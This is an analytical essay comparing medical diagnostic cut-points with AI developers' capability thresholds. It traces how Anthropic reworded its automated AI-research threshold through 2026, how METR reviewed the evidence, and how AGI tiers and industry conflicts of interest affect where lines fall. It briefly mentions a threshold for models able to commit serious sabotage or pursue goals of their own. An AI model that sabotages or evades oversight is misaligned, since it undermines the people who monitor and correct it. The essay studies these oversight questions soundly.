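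### A refusal and a reversal

Committees sometimes decline to widen a category. A DSM-5 working group proposed a diagnosis called attenuated psychosis syndrome so that people with weak or brief psychotic symptoms who had not lost touch with reality could be treated before they became seriously ill. Opponents replied that most such people never develop psychosis, and that many would be teenagers who might receive a frightening label and powerful drugs they did not need. The field trials had too few cases to show whether clinicians could diagnose the syndrome reliably. In 2012 the American Psychiatric Association moved it to a section for conditions that need more research.

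The main part of the manual still lists the syndrome as an example under a catch-all heading for "other specified" psychotic disorders, so clinicians can record it despite the refusal. Doctors may still use a category that a committee has kept off the official list.

In 2016, pathologists went further and stopped classifying one type of thyroid tumour as cancer. It had been diagnosed as a papillary thyroid cancer, but it was enclosed in a capsule that it had not broken through. Surgeons had often removed the whole thyroid gland and given radioactive iodine afterwards. Nikiforov and colleagues assembled 24 pathologists from seven countries to review old cases, including 109 patients with this tumour who had been followed for at least ten years. All 109 were alive with no sign of the disease, although 67 had had only half the gland removed and no radioactive iodine. Among 101 patients whose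 similar tumours had invaded the capsule or blood vessels, 12 had a bad outcome, such as a recurrence or distant spread.

The panel dropped the word "carcinoma" and renamed the non-invasive tumour "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. It estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year worldwide. None of the 109 patients had a recurrence, but the true rate could still be close to 3%, so the decision carried some risk. After other hospitals reported a few cases that had spread to lymph nodes, the panel tightened the criteria for the new name in 2018.

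Being able to look back over more than a decade helped the panel. Psychiatrists who wanted to restore the bereavement exclusion would have to collect similar evidence, but they would have no slides to re-examine and no outcome as clear as a recurrence.

### How a capability threshold can drift

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a release. It can avoid this by rewriting the threshold, relying on tests that miss the ability, or demanding more proof before conceding that the model has crossed it. Diagnoses widen through the same three kinds of change, made in the opposite direction.

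Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best case to examine because the company reworded it repeatedly as its models approached it. Here, a change "tightens" the threshold if it requires stronger safeguards sooner, and "loosens" it if it lets models become more capable before those safeguards are required.

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the policy by turning that threshold into a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing. It had decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The same revision tightened the policy by adding a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, because Anthropic feared that progress might then outrun its ability to evaluate new risks.

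| In force from | What would meet the AI research threshold | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | AI that can significantly advance AI development | New threshold |
| March 2025 (2.1) | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up progress | Mostly clarified |
| February 2026 (3.0) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Loosened |
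| April 2026 (3.1) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help | Mixed |
| July 2026 (3.4) | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI helped much | Loosened |

### The entry-level researcher disappears

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet the lower of the two levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had passed most of the automated tests.

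Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower level. Its single threshold is for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". This clearly loosened the policy, since such a team can do far more than one beginner, and the change came just as a model was getting close to the old level. It is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's record for the worry that thresholds are raised when models approach them.

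Anthropic did replace part of what it removed. If a model had reached the old lower level, the company would have had to explain how it was controlling the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Version 3.0 covers that risk with a separate threshold for models that have the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and it requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic had already begun publishing sabotage reports voluntarily when it could no longer confidently rule out the old level. Version 3.0 did not replace the requirement to treat an automated junior researcher as a milestone.

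METR's evaluators also reviewed the risk report that accompanied the new policy. They concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. They were criticizing the argument, and the claim could still be true.

### Doubling what?

The February wording about compressing two years into one could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that each researcher was getting twice as much done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning. Its example starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. At double that pace, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

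The two meanings differ greatly. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the rest of the 81-fold gain, which means improving 27-fold in one year instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three times the usual rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour such a speed-up would take. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms that improve two to three times as fast require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the figure at about ten times after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

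That tenfold estimate depends on a very simple model of research, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. But even a much lower figure would mean that researchers become twice as productive long before overall progress doubles. Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. For readers who had understood the threshold to mean researchers' productivity, the change made it much higher.

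Other parts of the April revision made the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic could now count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and needed to find only that automation was a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would now also meet the threshold. The company was more forthcoming in the policy's changelog than on its website, and acknowledged "some substantive changes".

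The comparison pace also changed. In February it was the actual pace from 2018 to 2024. In April it became an unobservable one, the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, counts progress as fast enough only if it is twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the best pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Suppose the best earlier pace was 10 points a year on a capability index, and progress would by now have slowed to 7 points a year without AI but is 15 with it. That is 2.1 times the expected pace, which is fast enough under the April wording, but only 1.5 times the best earlier pace, which is too slow under the July wording.

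Anthropic gave this kind of case as its reason for the change. It wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI begins to improve itself at a dramatically rising rate, and the overall trend may stay steady if AI's contribution only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. That reasoning makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but a threshold meant to protect human oversight would count this case. AI is already responsible for more than half of the year's improvement in the example, and people may be losing track of how their systems are built even at a steady pace.

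The July revision contains a smaller change in the same direction. It requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could lead to" this. Anthropic added conditions to this part of the threshold and removed none, so the July wording must be harder to meet.

### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. It attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to causes other than AI, but believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

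METR's evaluators read the unredacted version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), they calculated that the report's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined 1.3. If the estimate were 2% too low, the true figure would be above 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely.

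METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. Most of the researchers working on the question, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not. Both organisations had seen the same confidential evidence, and neither could be sure.

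The timing of the July revision matters more because the figure was so close to 2. If 1.97 compares progress with the best earlier pace, and progress without AI would have been slower than that pace, the April wording might already have been met. Outsiders cannot tell whether the revision changed the verdict, because Anthropic has not published the figures for both comparisons.

On the same day, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded the next day that the threshold had been crossed. That conclusion assumes that the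 pace before October 2025 is a fair estimate of the fastest Anthropic could have gone without much help from AI.

Anthropic's own position changed over about two weeks, in three versions of the document it filed before selling shares to the public:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
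| November 2 | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that this does not contradict the next day's filing, which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

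The written threshold was the same on November 10 as in August, but Anthropic now relied on the word "expect", which had been in the policy since April. This tightened the rule in practice, because the company did not wait for proof in its benchmark results, which reflect research that is already finished. It also counts against the simplest version of the fear that companies will keep raising the bar. A company determined never to cross its threshold could have kept citing the uncertainty, and most of the experts would have had some sympathy.

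However, outsiders have little to check the decision against. Anthropic did not identify the future models, estimate how much they would speed up its research or give a date, and it asked METR to leave out its forecasts, among other material. A developer that can use private forecasts to declare a threshold met could also use them to declare it not met.

Crossing the threshold also came to require less. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Under version 3.0, according to GovAI, the company commits at the AI research threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Comparing definitions alone would not reveal this kind of change, because a cut-point can stay in place while crossing it requires less.

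Not all revisions move a threshold in one direction. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could significantly help a moderately funded team of experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May it has covered AI that could take the place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in an effort to make a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said it made the change to match more closely the danger it was concerned about. The revision raised the required ability but lowered the required damage, so nobody can tell from the wording alone whether more or fewer models would now qualify.

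### Eight questions before moving a threshold

*Guidance for Modifying the Definition of Diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) gives an eight-item checklist for panels that want to change the definition of a disease. In the count of widened definitions, which Jenny Doust also worked on, no panel had properly weighed the harms of its changes. Each item on the checklist has a counterpart for a capability threshold. The last column of the table applies the items to Anthropic's July revision, based on the explanation in its changelog.

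| For a disease | For a capability threshold | The July revision |
|---|---|---|
| How does the new definition differ from the old one? | Which words changed, and do they make the threshold easier or harder to meet? | Explains the main change, but not that it makes the threshold harder to meet |
| How many more or fewer people will have the disease? | Which recent models would get a different verdict? | Not stated |
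| What prompted the change? | What prompted it, and how close was the nearest model? | Names the problem case, but not how close the models were |
| Does the new definition predict important outcomes better? | Does the new wording give a better warning of harm? | Offers an argument but no data |
| How precise and accurate is it? | Would independent teams reach the same verdict? | Admits that the threshold is hard to put into practice |
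| What do the newly classified patients gain? | What does the change gain, such as fewer needless delays? | Says what the threshold should capture |
| What harm could they suffer? | What could go wrong if safeguards arrive later, or too early? | Not discussed |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Who weighed them, and on what evidence? | No published comparison |

The question about the nearest model is an addition. A single patient has little influence on where a panel draws the line for diabetes, but a developer usually knows the results of the model closest to its threshold before it changes the wording. Anthropic could have let readers compare the verdicts under the April and July wordings by publishing just two numbers, one for each comparison pace.

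Doctors designed the checklist mainly to restrain the widening of diagnoses, so it gives a lot of weight to the harm of unnecessary treatment. For AI, loosening a threshold should carry the heavier burden of proof, because a needless safeguard wastes a developer's money and time, while a missing one could do far more harm to other people. But developers should have to explain tightening a threshold too, because needless safeguards can keep useful models from researchers who defend against the same dangers.

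The checklist applies only when somebody proposes new wording, but tests and interpretations can change without a proposal. When Anthropic's automated tests stopped being informative, a staff survey took their place, which changed the evidence behind the verdict without changing the threshold's wording. A developer could watch for this by keeping a few complete evaluation records from past models, including some close calls, and giving them to its current assessors every year without the original verdicts. If the assessors began to pass models that their predecessors had flagged, the standard would have drifted.

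## When a category is mistaken for a thing

Reification means treating a category that people made for convenience as if it were a thing found in nature. Nobody has found a natural boundary between four symptoms of depression and five, but people say that a patient with five "has depression", much as they say someone has measles. A reified category is hard to correct because researchers build their studies on it instead of testing it.

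### How the DSM became a prison

Steven Hyman directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the largest funder of mental health research, from 1996 to 2001. *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) describes DSM diagnoses as heuristics, tools to use until science offers something better. Most researchers understood this, but their work required them to treat the diagnoses as natural kinds, categories that exist whether or not anyone has defined them. Hyman called the result "an unintended epistemic prison".

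The experts who reviewed grant applications for NIMH almost always required DSM criteria, and so did most journal editors. A team looking for genes linked to schizophrenia therefore recruited people who met the criteria. Many teams recorded only enough about each person to make the diagnosis, so if they found no genes, they could not regroup the same people by, say, poor memory and see whether that worked better. Such a study could reveal something about schizophrenia, but it could not show that people with that diagnosis were the wrong group to study. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* (2014) adds that a diagnosis comes to seem more solid as findings about it accumulate.

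The manual also affected drug development. Antipsychotic drugs reduce hallucinations and delusions, but many people with schizophrenia remain disabled because they have trouble holding information in mind and controlling their thoughts. In the late 1990s NIMH wanted companies to look for drugs that would help with these problems. The DSM-IV criteria for schizophrenia did not mention them, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held that it could not, on its own, recognise them as a condition for which it could approve a drug. NIMH, the FDA, universities and companies had to hold a series of meetings to create a way for such a drug to be approved.

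An arbitrary cut-point can even produce a new disorder. Psychiatrists agree that schizophrenia is chronic, but the DSM defined "chronic" as at least six months of illness, while the World Health Organization's ICD-10 required one month of symptoms. The DSM then added schizophreniform disorder to cover people who had been ill for less than six months. Hyman complains in his 2015 essay *Psychiatric diagnosis* that the DSM then treated this filler category as an independent condition.

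Hyman relies largely on his experience of running one institute, not on a count of rejected proposals. Researchers could also show that the DSM's categories were wrong while still using them, although this took enormous samples and several decades. Some of the best evidence against the categories' boundaries came from genetic studies of patients with DSM diagnoses. By 2015, international groups had analysed the DNA of nearly 50,000 people with schizophrenia, and Hyman reports that about 70% of the common genetic variants involved were shared with bipolar disorder.

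### Two attempts to start again

NIMH launched the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, in 2009 so that researchers would not have to base their studies on the manual's diagnoses. RDoC replaces those diagnoses with basic functions that vary from person to person, such as responding to threat, responding to reward and controlling attention. Researchers study a function in both healthy and ill people, using brain scans, behaviour and patients' own reports. RDoC was never meant to be a manual for clinicians.

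RDoC seems to have changed what researchers study. Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, had a language model classify the summaries of 8,897 grants awarded between 2003 and 2023. About 20% crossed diagnostic boundaries, and that share rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year, though Perlis could not show how much of the rise was due to RDoC. The grants that crossed boundaries led to more publications than others, but their odds of producing a patent were 63% lower. Patents are a crude measure of progress in psychiatry, but patients have not benefited much yet by other measures either.

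Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues report in *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (2026) that no regulator has approved a treatment developed explicitly on RDoC principles. The most promising candidate was aticaprant, a drug for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. An early trial recruited people with anhedonia whether their diagnosis was depression, an anxiety disorder or PTSD. Compared with a placebo, the drug increased activity in a brain region involved in reward and improved patients' reports of pleasure. The final-stage trial recruited patients with DSM depression and measured the drug's effect on a general depression scale. The company stopped that trial in March 2025 because the drug was not working well enough.

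Magaraggia and colleagues see this as an example of how a drug aimed at one function can fail when the last trial goes back to DSM categories. Another possible explanation is that the drug is too weak. A similar drug, navacaprant, failed in a final-stage trial that did include a measure of anhedonia.

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, starts from symptoms instead of brain functions. Its designers built a hierarchy based on which symptoms tend to occur together. The bottom level has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness. These combine into six broad spectra, with a single general factor at the top. A patient gets a score on each dimension instead of a list of diagnoses. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025) reports that HiTOP is more reliable than traditional diagnosis and predicts more, although several of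 HiTOP's developers are among the paper's 26 authors.

Studies have not yet shown that HiTOP helps clinicians choose treatments. Argyriou, Prestigiacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection*, reviewed studies of whether dimensions like HiTOP's predict who benefits from which talking therapy, and found only preliminary evidence. *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space using the high-dimensional symptom space* measured how much American adolescents' symptoms differed. Two adolescents with the same DSM diagnosis differed almost as much as two with different diagnoses (8.5 against 8.8 on the study's scale). Grouping them by high scores on HiTOP-style dimensions did no better (8.7 against 8.9), though this comparison is a little unfair to HiTOP because it used a cut-point to turn the dimensions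 back into categories.

### Why clinicians still use the manual

McGorry and colleagues, who include leading figures from both RDoC and HiTOP, conclude that neither is "yet fit for purpose". Clinicians have to treat patients in the meantime, and in much of the world payment depends on a diagnostic code. A clinician who gives up categories may therefore still need one to get paid. *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* reports that HiTOP's developers have produced a tool that translates its dimensions into those codes.

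But clinicians also have a better reason to keep the DSM, which is that a fixed convention can be useful even if it matches no boundary in nature. Fifty years ago, for example, the gap between American and British rates of diagnosing schizophrenia affected treatment, because lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia. Shared criteria helped without anyone having to discover what either illness was.

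According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), the committee planning the next DSM accepts that the diagnoses are not natural kinds. It now defends the manual on the grounds that clinicians have to choose among a limited number of options. For example, a psychiatrist either prescribes lithium or does not.

This defence supports having a convention, but not any particular one. Doctors commonly diagnose high blood pressure at 140 millimetres of mercury. Hardly anyone thinks the body changes suddenly at that number, but doctors chose it using evidence about heart attacks and strokes, and they can move it when the evidence changes. Most DSM cut-points lack such support. Prolonged grief disorder requires 12 months of grief in adults, reportedly because the shorter period supported by research might have caused a public backlash. That may have been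 sensible, but a threshold chosen for that reason is not evidence that grief becomes an illness after a year.

### Six out of ten

Gleason scores for prostate cancer go up to 10, but pathologists came to give almost no scores below 6. A man told that his cancer was a 6 out of 10 could reasonably think it was moderately severe, when it was the mildest grade his pathologist was likely to report.

The pathologist Jonathan Epstein and colleagues tested a replacement in 2016, using the records of 20,845 men who had their prostates removed at five academic hospitals. They sorted the scores into five grade groups and compared how often the cancer came back in each, as shown by a rise in the blood protein PSA.

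| Grade group | Gleason score | Recurrence rate relative to group 1 | Free of recurrence after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 96% |
| 2 | 7 (3 + 4) | 1.9 | 88% |
| 3 | 7 (4 + 3) | 5.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 8 | 8.0 | 48% |
| 5 | 9 or 10 | 11.7 | 26% |

The new groups also separated two kinds of cancer that shared a score of 7. Within five years, cancer recurred in about 12% of men whose tumours were mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4, and in 37% of men whose tumours were mostly pattern 4 with some pattern 3. Recurrence here means a rising PSA, and many men with a rising PSA never die of the disease, so these figures do not measure how deadly each group is, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledged. But the groups are in the right order, and a man in group 1 of 5 no longer needs an explanation of why 6 is the lowest score.

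### Is grade group 1 cancer?

Some urologists want to go further and stop calling grade group 1 tumours cancer. In 2022 Scott Eggener and colleagues argued that these tumours almost never spread, and that the word "cancer" frightens men into surgery or radiotherapy that can leave them incontinent or impotent. Good evidence supports the first claim. Ross and colleagues (2012) searched the records of more than 14,000 men whose removed prostates had a Gleason score of 6 or less, and found 22 whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. When they reread the 19 cases with slides available, all 19 contained higher-grade cancer that the first pathologist had not reported.

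The word "cancer" affects decisions, at least hypothetical ones. Berlin and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between treatment and monitoring for a low-grade tumour, and varied its name but not its risk. When they replaced the cancer terms with milder ones, the share choosing monitoring rose from 76% to 91% among healthy men, and from 75% to 82% among men who had the condition.

Epstein and the urologist Adam Kibel opposed the change, also in 2022. Under the microscope, these tumours invade the surrounding tissue as other cancers do, and some grow beyond the prostate. A biopsy needle also samples only a small part of the gland. In many published series, between a fifth and a third of men with grade group 1 on biopsy turned out to have a higher grade when surgeons removed the prostate. A man told he does not have cancer might skip the follow-up tests that would find a higher-grade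 tumour.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The evidence that grade group 1 doesn't spread comes from whole prostates, which pathologists could search for anything worse. A man deciding whether to have surgery has only a biopsy result. The pathologists who removed "carcinoma" from the name of a thyroid tumour had an easier case, because they diagnose that tumour after surgery, when they can examine its entire capsule. For prostate biopsies, Epstein and Kibel have the better argument for now. Doctors can reduce unnecessary surgery by explaining how low the risk is and offering monitoring, and its growing use shows that many men will accept it even for something called cancer.

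### Clusters held together by causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd described a kind of category between the two considered so far, natural kinds with sharp boundaries and conventions that people invented. He called it a homeostatic property cluster. Its members share many properties, though perhaps no single property is common to all of them. Its boundaries can be blurred, but causes in the world keep the properties together. A biological species is the standard example. Tigers resemble one another because they breed together and share ancestors, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

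In 2011 Kenneth Kendler, Peter Zachar and Carl Craver proposed that the symptoms of a psychiatric disorder may belong together because they cause one another, even if no single fault in the brain lies behind them all. In depression, for instance, worry may disturb sleep, lack of sleep may cause tiredness, and a tired person may stop seeing friends and feel worse. This would explain why patients with the same diagnosis can differ so much. The idea can also be tested, because treating one symptom should improve others. The evidence is still limited, since most studies of how symptoms are connected measured them only once and so could not show which came first.

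*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies the idea to AGI. Reynolds objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system's ten abilities only once, although a general intelligence also needs something that keeps its abilities together when conditions change. A model might recall a user's preferences only because the whole conversation is still in its context window, and be unable to recall them in a new session.

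Reynolds proposes three measures of stability, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability compares a system's scores on the ten abilities before and after a change, such as a delay or the loss of a search tool. If *r* is the average correlation between the two sets of scores, the measure is (1 + *r*) / 2.
- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions without notes or tools.
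- Error decay measures how far a system reduces its mistakes over about five attempts with feedback, with a penalty for attempts that make things worse.

The overall index is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so one low score pulls it down sharply. A system that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets about 0.55, whereas the ordinary average of those scores is 0.67. Reynolds then combines this index with a weighted score for ability to define three tiers of regulation.

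| Tier | Ability score | Stability index | Further condition | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | – | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Durable learning above 0.7 after three days | Independent safety audits and outside attempts to break the safeguards |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | All three measures above levels set from human results | Restrictions on use, alignment tests and a study of effects on society |

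Reynolds offers the numbers as placeholders until researchers have tested many systems, and makes predictions that could prove the approach wrong, which most definitions of AGI do not include. For example, of two systems with the same ability score, the more stable one should do better in real use within six months.

The details have problems, though. Reynolds argues that a system unable to store new memories lacks something essential to intelligence, yet suggests giving memory storage a weight of only 7%, compared with 10% in the scheme Reynolds criticizes. A system that scored zero on storage and full marks on everything else would therefore get 93% instead of 90%. The profile measure also does not detect a uniform decline. If a delay halved all ten scores, their pattern would not change, and the system would still get a perfect 1 on this measure. Reynolds recommends reporting the size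 of the drop separately, but the tiers do not use it.

Using the tiers for safety creates a more serious problem. If a system such as GPT-5 retained nothing from one session to the next, its stability index would be close to zero and it would fall outside all three tiers, however capable it was. But a model can help someone design a weapon in a single afternoon, even if it retains nothing afterward. Reynolds says that the extra conditions make the tiers harder to game, which is true if developers want a high score. But a developer that wanted to avoid an audit would only have to fail one condition.

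AI abilities may also not form a cluster at all. In people, reasoning, memory and knowledge tend to rise and fall together, and the suggested weights rely on those human patterns. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, a combination that hardly ever occurs in a healthy adult. Future systems may have mechanisms that hold their abilities together as human development does. Until researchers find such mechanisms, "AGI" is a convention based on how abilities cluster in people.

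### Does "Level 3" invite the same mistake?

Morris and colleagues do not present their levels as natural kinds, and no one thinks the 90th percentile is a natural boundary. But Hyman found that cautions in the DSM did little to stop people from treating its diagnoses as real entities. DSM-IV, for example, warned that its categories did not settle legal questions about mental disorder.

Systems at the same level can have very different abilities, though people may assume they are alike. Suppose a rule puts a system at Level 3 if it reaches the 90th percentile on at least six of ten faculties. Two Level 3 systems might then share only two strong faculties, just as two patients with depression may share only one symptom. One system might be excellent at planning and poor at social reasoning, and the other the reverse. The first might be more useful to a burglar and the second to a fraudster,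 so someone who knew only that both were at Level 3 would not know which danger to prepare for. A different rule would change which systems qualify, but a single level would still not show how they differ.

Reification can also shape what people build. Most drug trials for depression enrol patients who have depression and nothing else, because that is the condition on the label. According to Hyman, in larger trials with more typical patients, the treatments worked less well in those who also had symptoms such as anxiety. AI developers are similarly tempted to train a model on material like the test, or give it tools that raise its score, and then treat the score as the ability. Reynolds suggests choosing the test conditions by lottery from a published list and revealing the choice only afterwards, so developers know the kind of test but cannot prepare for the exact version.

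People can also argue about whether a system has crossed a line instead of how dangerous it is. In 2023 a research team reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that critics largely agreed with the team about what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. The paper also tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that one of five families of definitions supports the claim, three do not, and the fifth is inconclusive without data on how far AI replaces workers. A hospital could not use any of these findings to determine whether the model could break into its computers.

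However, a dispute over a line can also lead to useful research. Because Anthropic had a threshold at a twofold speedup of AI research, METR's evaluators examined confidential evidence about how fast the models were improving. The exact position of the threshold was arbitrary, since a speedup of 1.97 is hardly safer than one of 2.03, but the threshold was useful because it was about a particular danger. People would have learned less from an argument about whether those models were AGI.

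The list of dangerous abilities in a developer's safety policy is therefore the closer parallel to Hyman's prison. Evaluators build tests for the abilities on the list, and a missing ability may get less attention, as memory problems did in schizophrenia. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list a few months before Google added large-scale manipulation, so an ability missing from one list may be on another. It is not known whether the lists have narrowed research as the DSM did. Someone could find out by sorting published safety evaluations by topic, as Perlis did with grants, and counting those that studied dangerous abilities no policy named.

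### Policy still needs lines

Even if a model's danger is a matter of degree, a regulator has to decide whether its developer must have a safety audit. Hyman accepts the same for psychiatry, where someone has to decide who gets treatment and what insurance covers even if disorders differ from health only by degree. Hyman regards that as a policy decision that should draw on evidence about symptoms, disability and long-term outcomes.

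Treating a cut-point as a policy decision makes it easier to have more than one. McGorry and colleagues point out that a doctor can use a low cut-point to offer advice and a higher one to prescribe a drug with serious side effects. They recommend trying several cut-points on the same patients and comparing how well each predicts the outcome that matters for the decision. AI evaluators could do the same with one set of test results. A developer may need to protect a model against theft at one score and limit who can use it at another, and can make both decisions without settling whether the model is AGI.

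The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a poor measure of what a model can do, but hardly anyone would mistake it for a boundary in nature. People are more likely to make that mistake with "expert" and "general intelligence", because they already use those words for something they believe is real.

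## Commercial interests in where the lines fall

When psychiatrists widen the definition of depression, companies that make antidepressants gain potential customers. When an AI developer reports that its model has reached a higher capability level, it may attract investors, but it may also have to pay for safeguards or delay a release. Many of the people who set or apply these boundaries therefore have money at stake. Researchers have counted the financial ties of psychiatric panel members since 2006. For AI, the evidence comes from contracts, safety policies and a share prospectus.

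### Counting the ties

In 2006, the psychologist Lisa Cosgrove and colleagues published the first count of DSM contributors' financial links to drug companies. They searched journal disclosures, patents and court records for 170 people who had worked on DSM-IV or its text revision, and found that 56% had at least one link, most often research funding. Everyone on the panels for mood disorders and for schizophrenia had one.

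The American Psychiatric Association then introduced a disclosure policy for DSM-5. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found no reduction in ties under the new policy. Writing in the BMJ, Davis, Cosgrove and colleagues (2024) studied the 2022 text revision using Open Payments, a public database in which American drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors. This meant they didn't have to rely on what members chose to disclose.

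| Group | Source of the data | Share with industry ties |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-IV task force | Public records | 57% |
| DSM-5 task force | Members' own disclosures | 69% |
| DSM-5-TR, 92 US doctors | Payment records, 2016–2019 | 60% |
| 14 panels defining common conditions | Disclosures in the panels' publications | 75% on average |

The 55 doctors with payments in the DSM-5-TR study received $14.2 million over four years, an average of about $260,000 each. The average is misleading because some received little more than meals, while others ran large company-funded trials. The study could not cover another 76 contributors because the database leaves out foreign doctors and most psychologists.

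The last row comes from Moynihan and colleagues, who counted widened definitions and also recorded who sat on each panel. Members with company ties chaired 12 of the 14 panels, and the typical member with ties had them to seven companies. Conflicts of interest are also common outside psychiatry. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* cites a study of 50 neurology guidelines in which 77% of the authors had at least one conflict.

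The apparent rise from 57% to 69% is weak evidence that psychiatrists' ties to industry grew. Cosgrove's team had to search for the DSM-IV ties years later and probably missed some, whereas DSM-5 members had to declare theirs. The share of members with ties also fell on some of the panels where drugs matter most. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, reports that 83% of the DSM-5 panel for psychotic disorders had ties, down from 100% for DSM-IV, though everyone on the sleep disorders panel had them.

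### What a tie cannot prove

None of these studies shows that a payment changed a criterion. Companies and panels both look for leading experts, so they would often choose the same people even if the money had no effect. A drug company may also choose a psychiatrist as a speaker because she already believes that doctors miss many cases of ADHD.

To detect an effect of commercial ties, researchers would have to compare panels with many ties to panels with few. Moynihan and colleagues could not do this, because most panels had many ties and only one panel narrowed its definition. In a counterexample from DSM-5, the psychotic disorders panel proposed attenuated psychosis syndrome, which might have created a new market for antipsychotic drugs among teenagers, but the association kept it out of the list of official diagnoses.

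Drug trials offer a better comparison because some succeed and others fail. According to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a study of 397 lead investigators found that the odds of a favourable result were 3.57 times as high when the investigator had a financial tie. This does not show that the ties caused the favourable results, since companies may work most closely with investigators on their most promising drugs.

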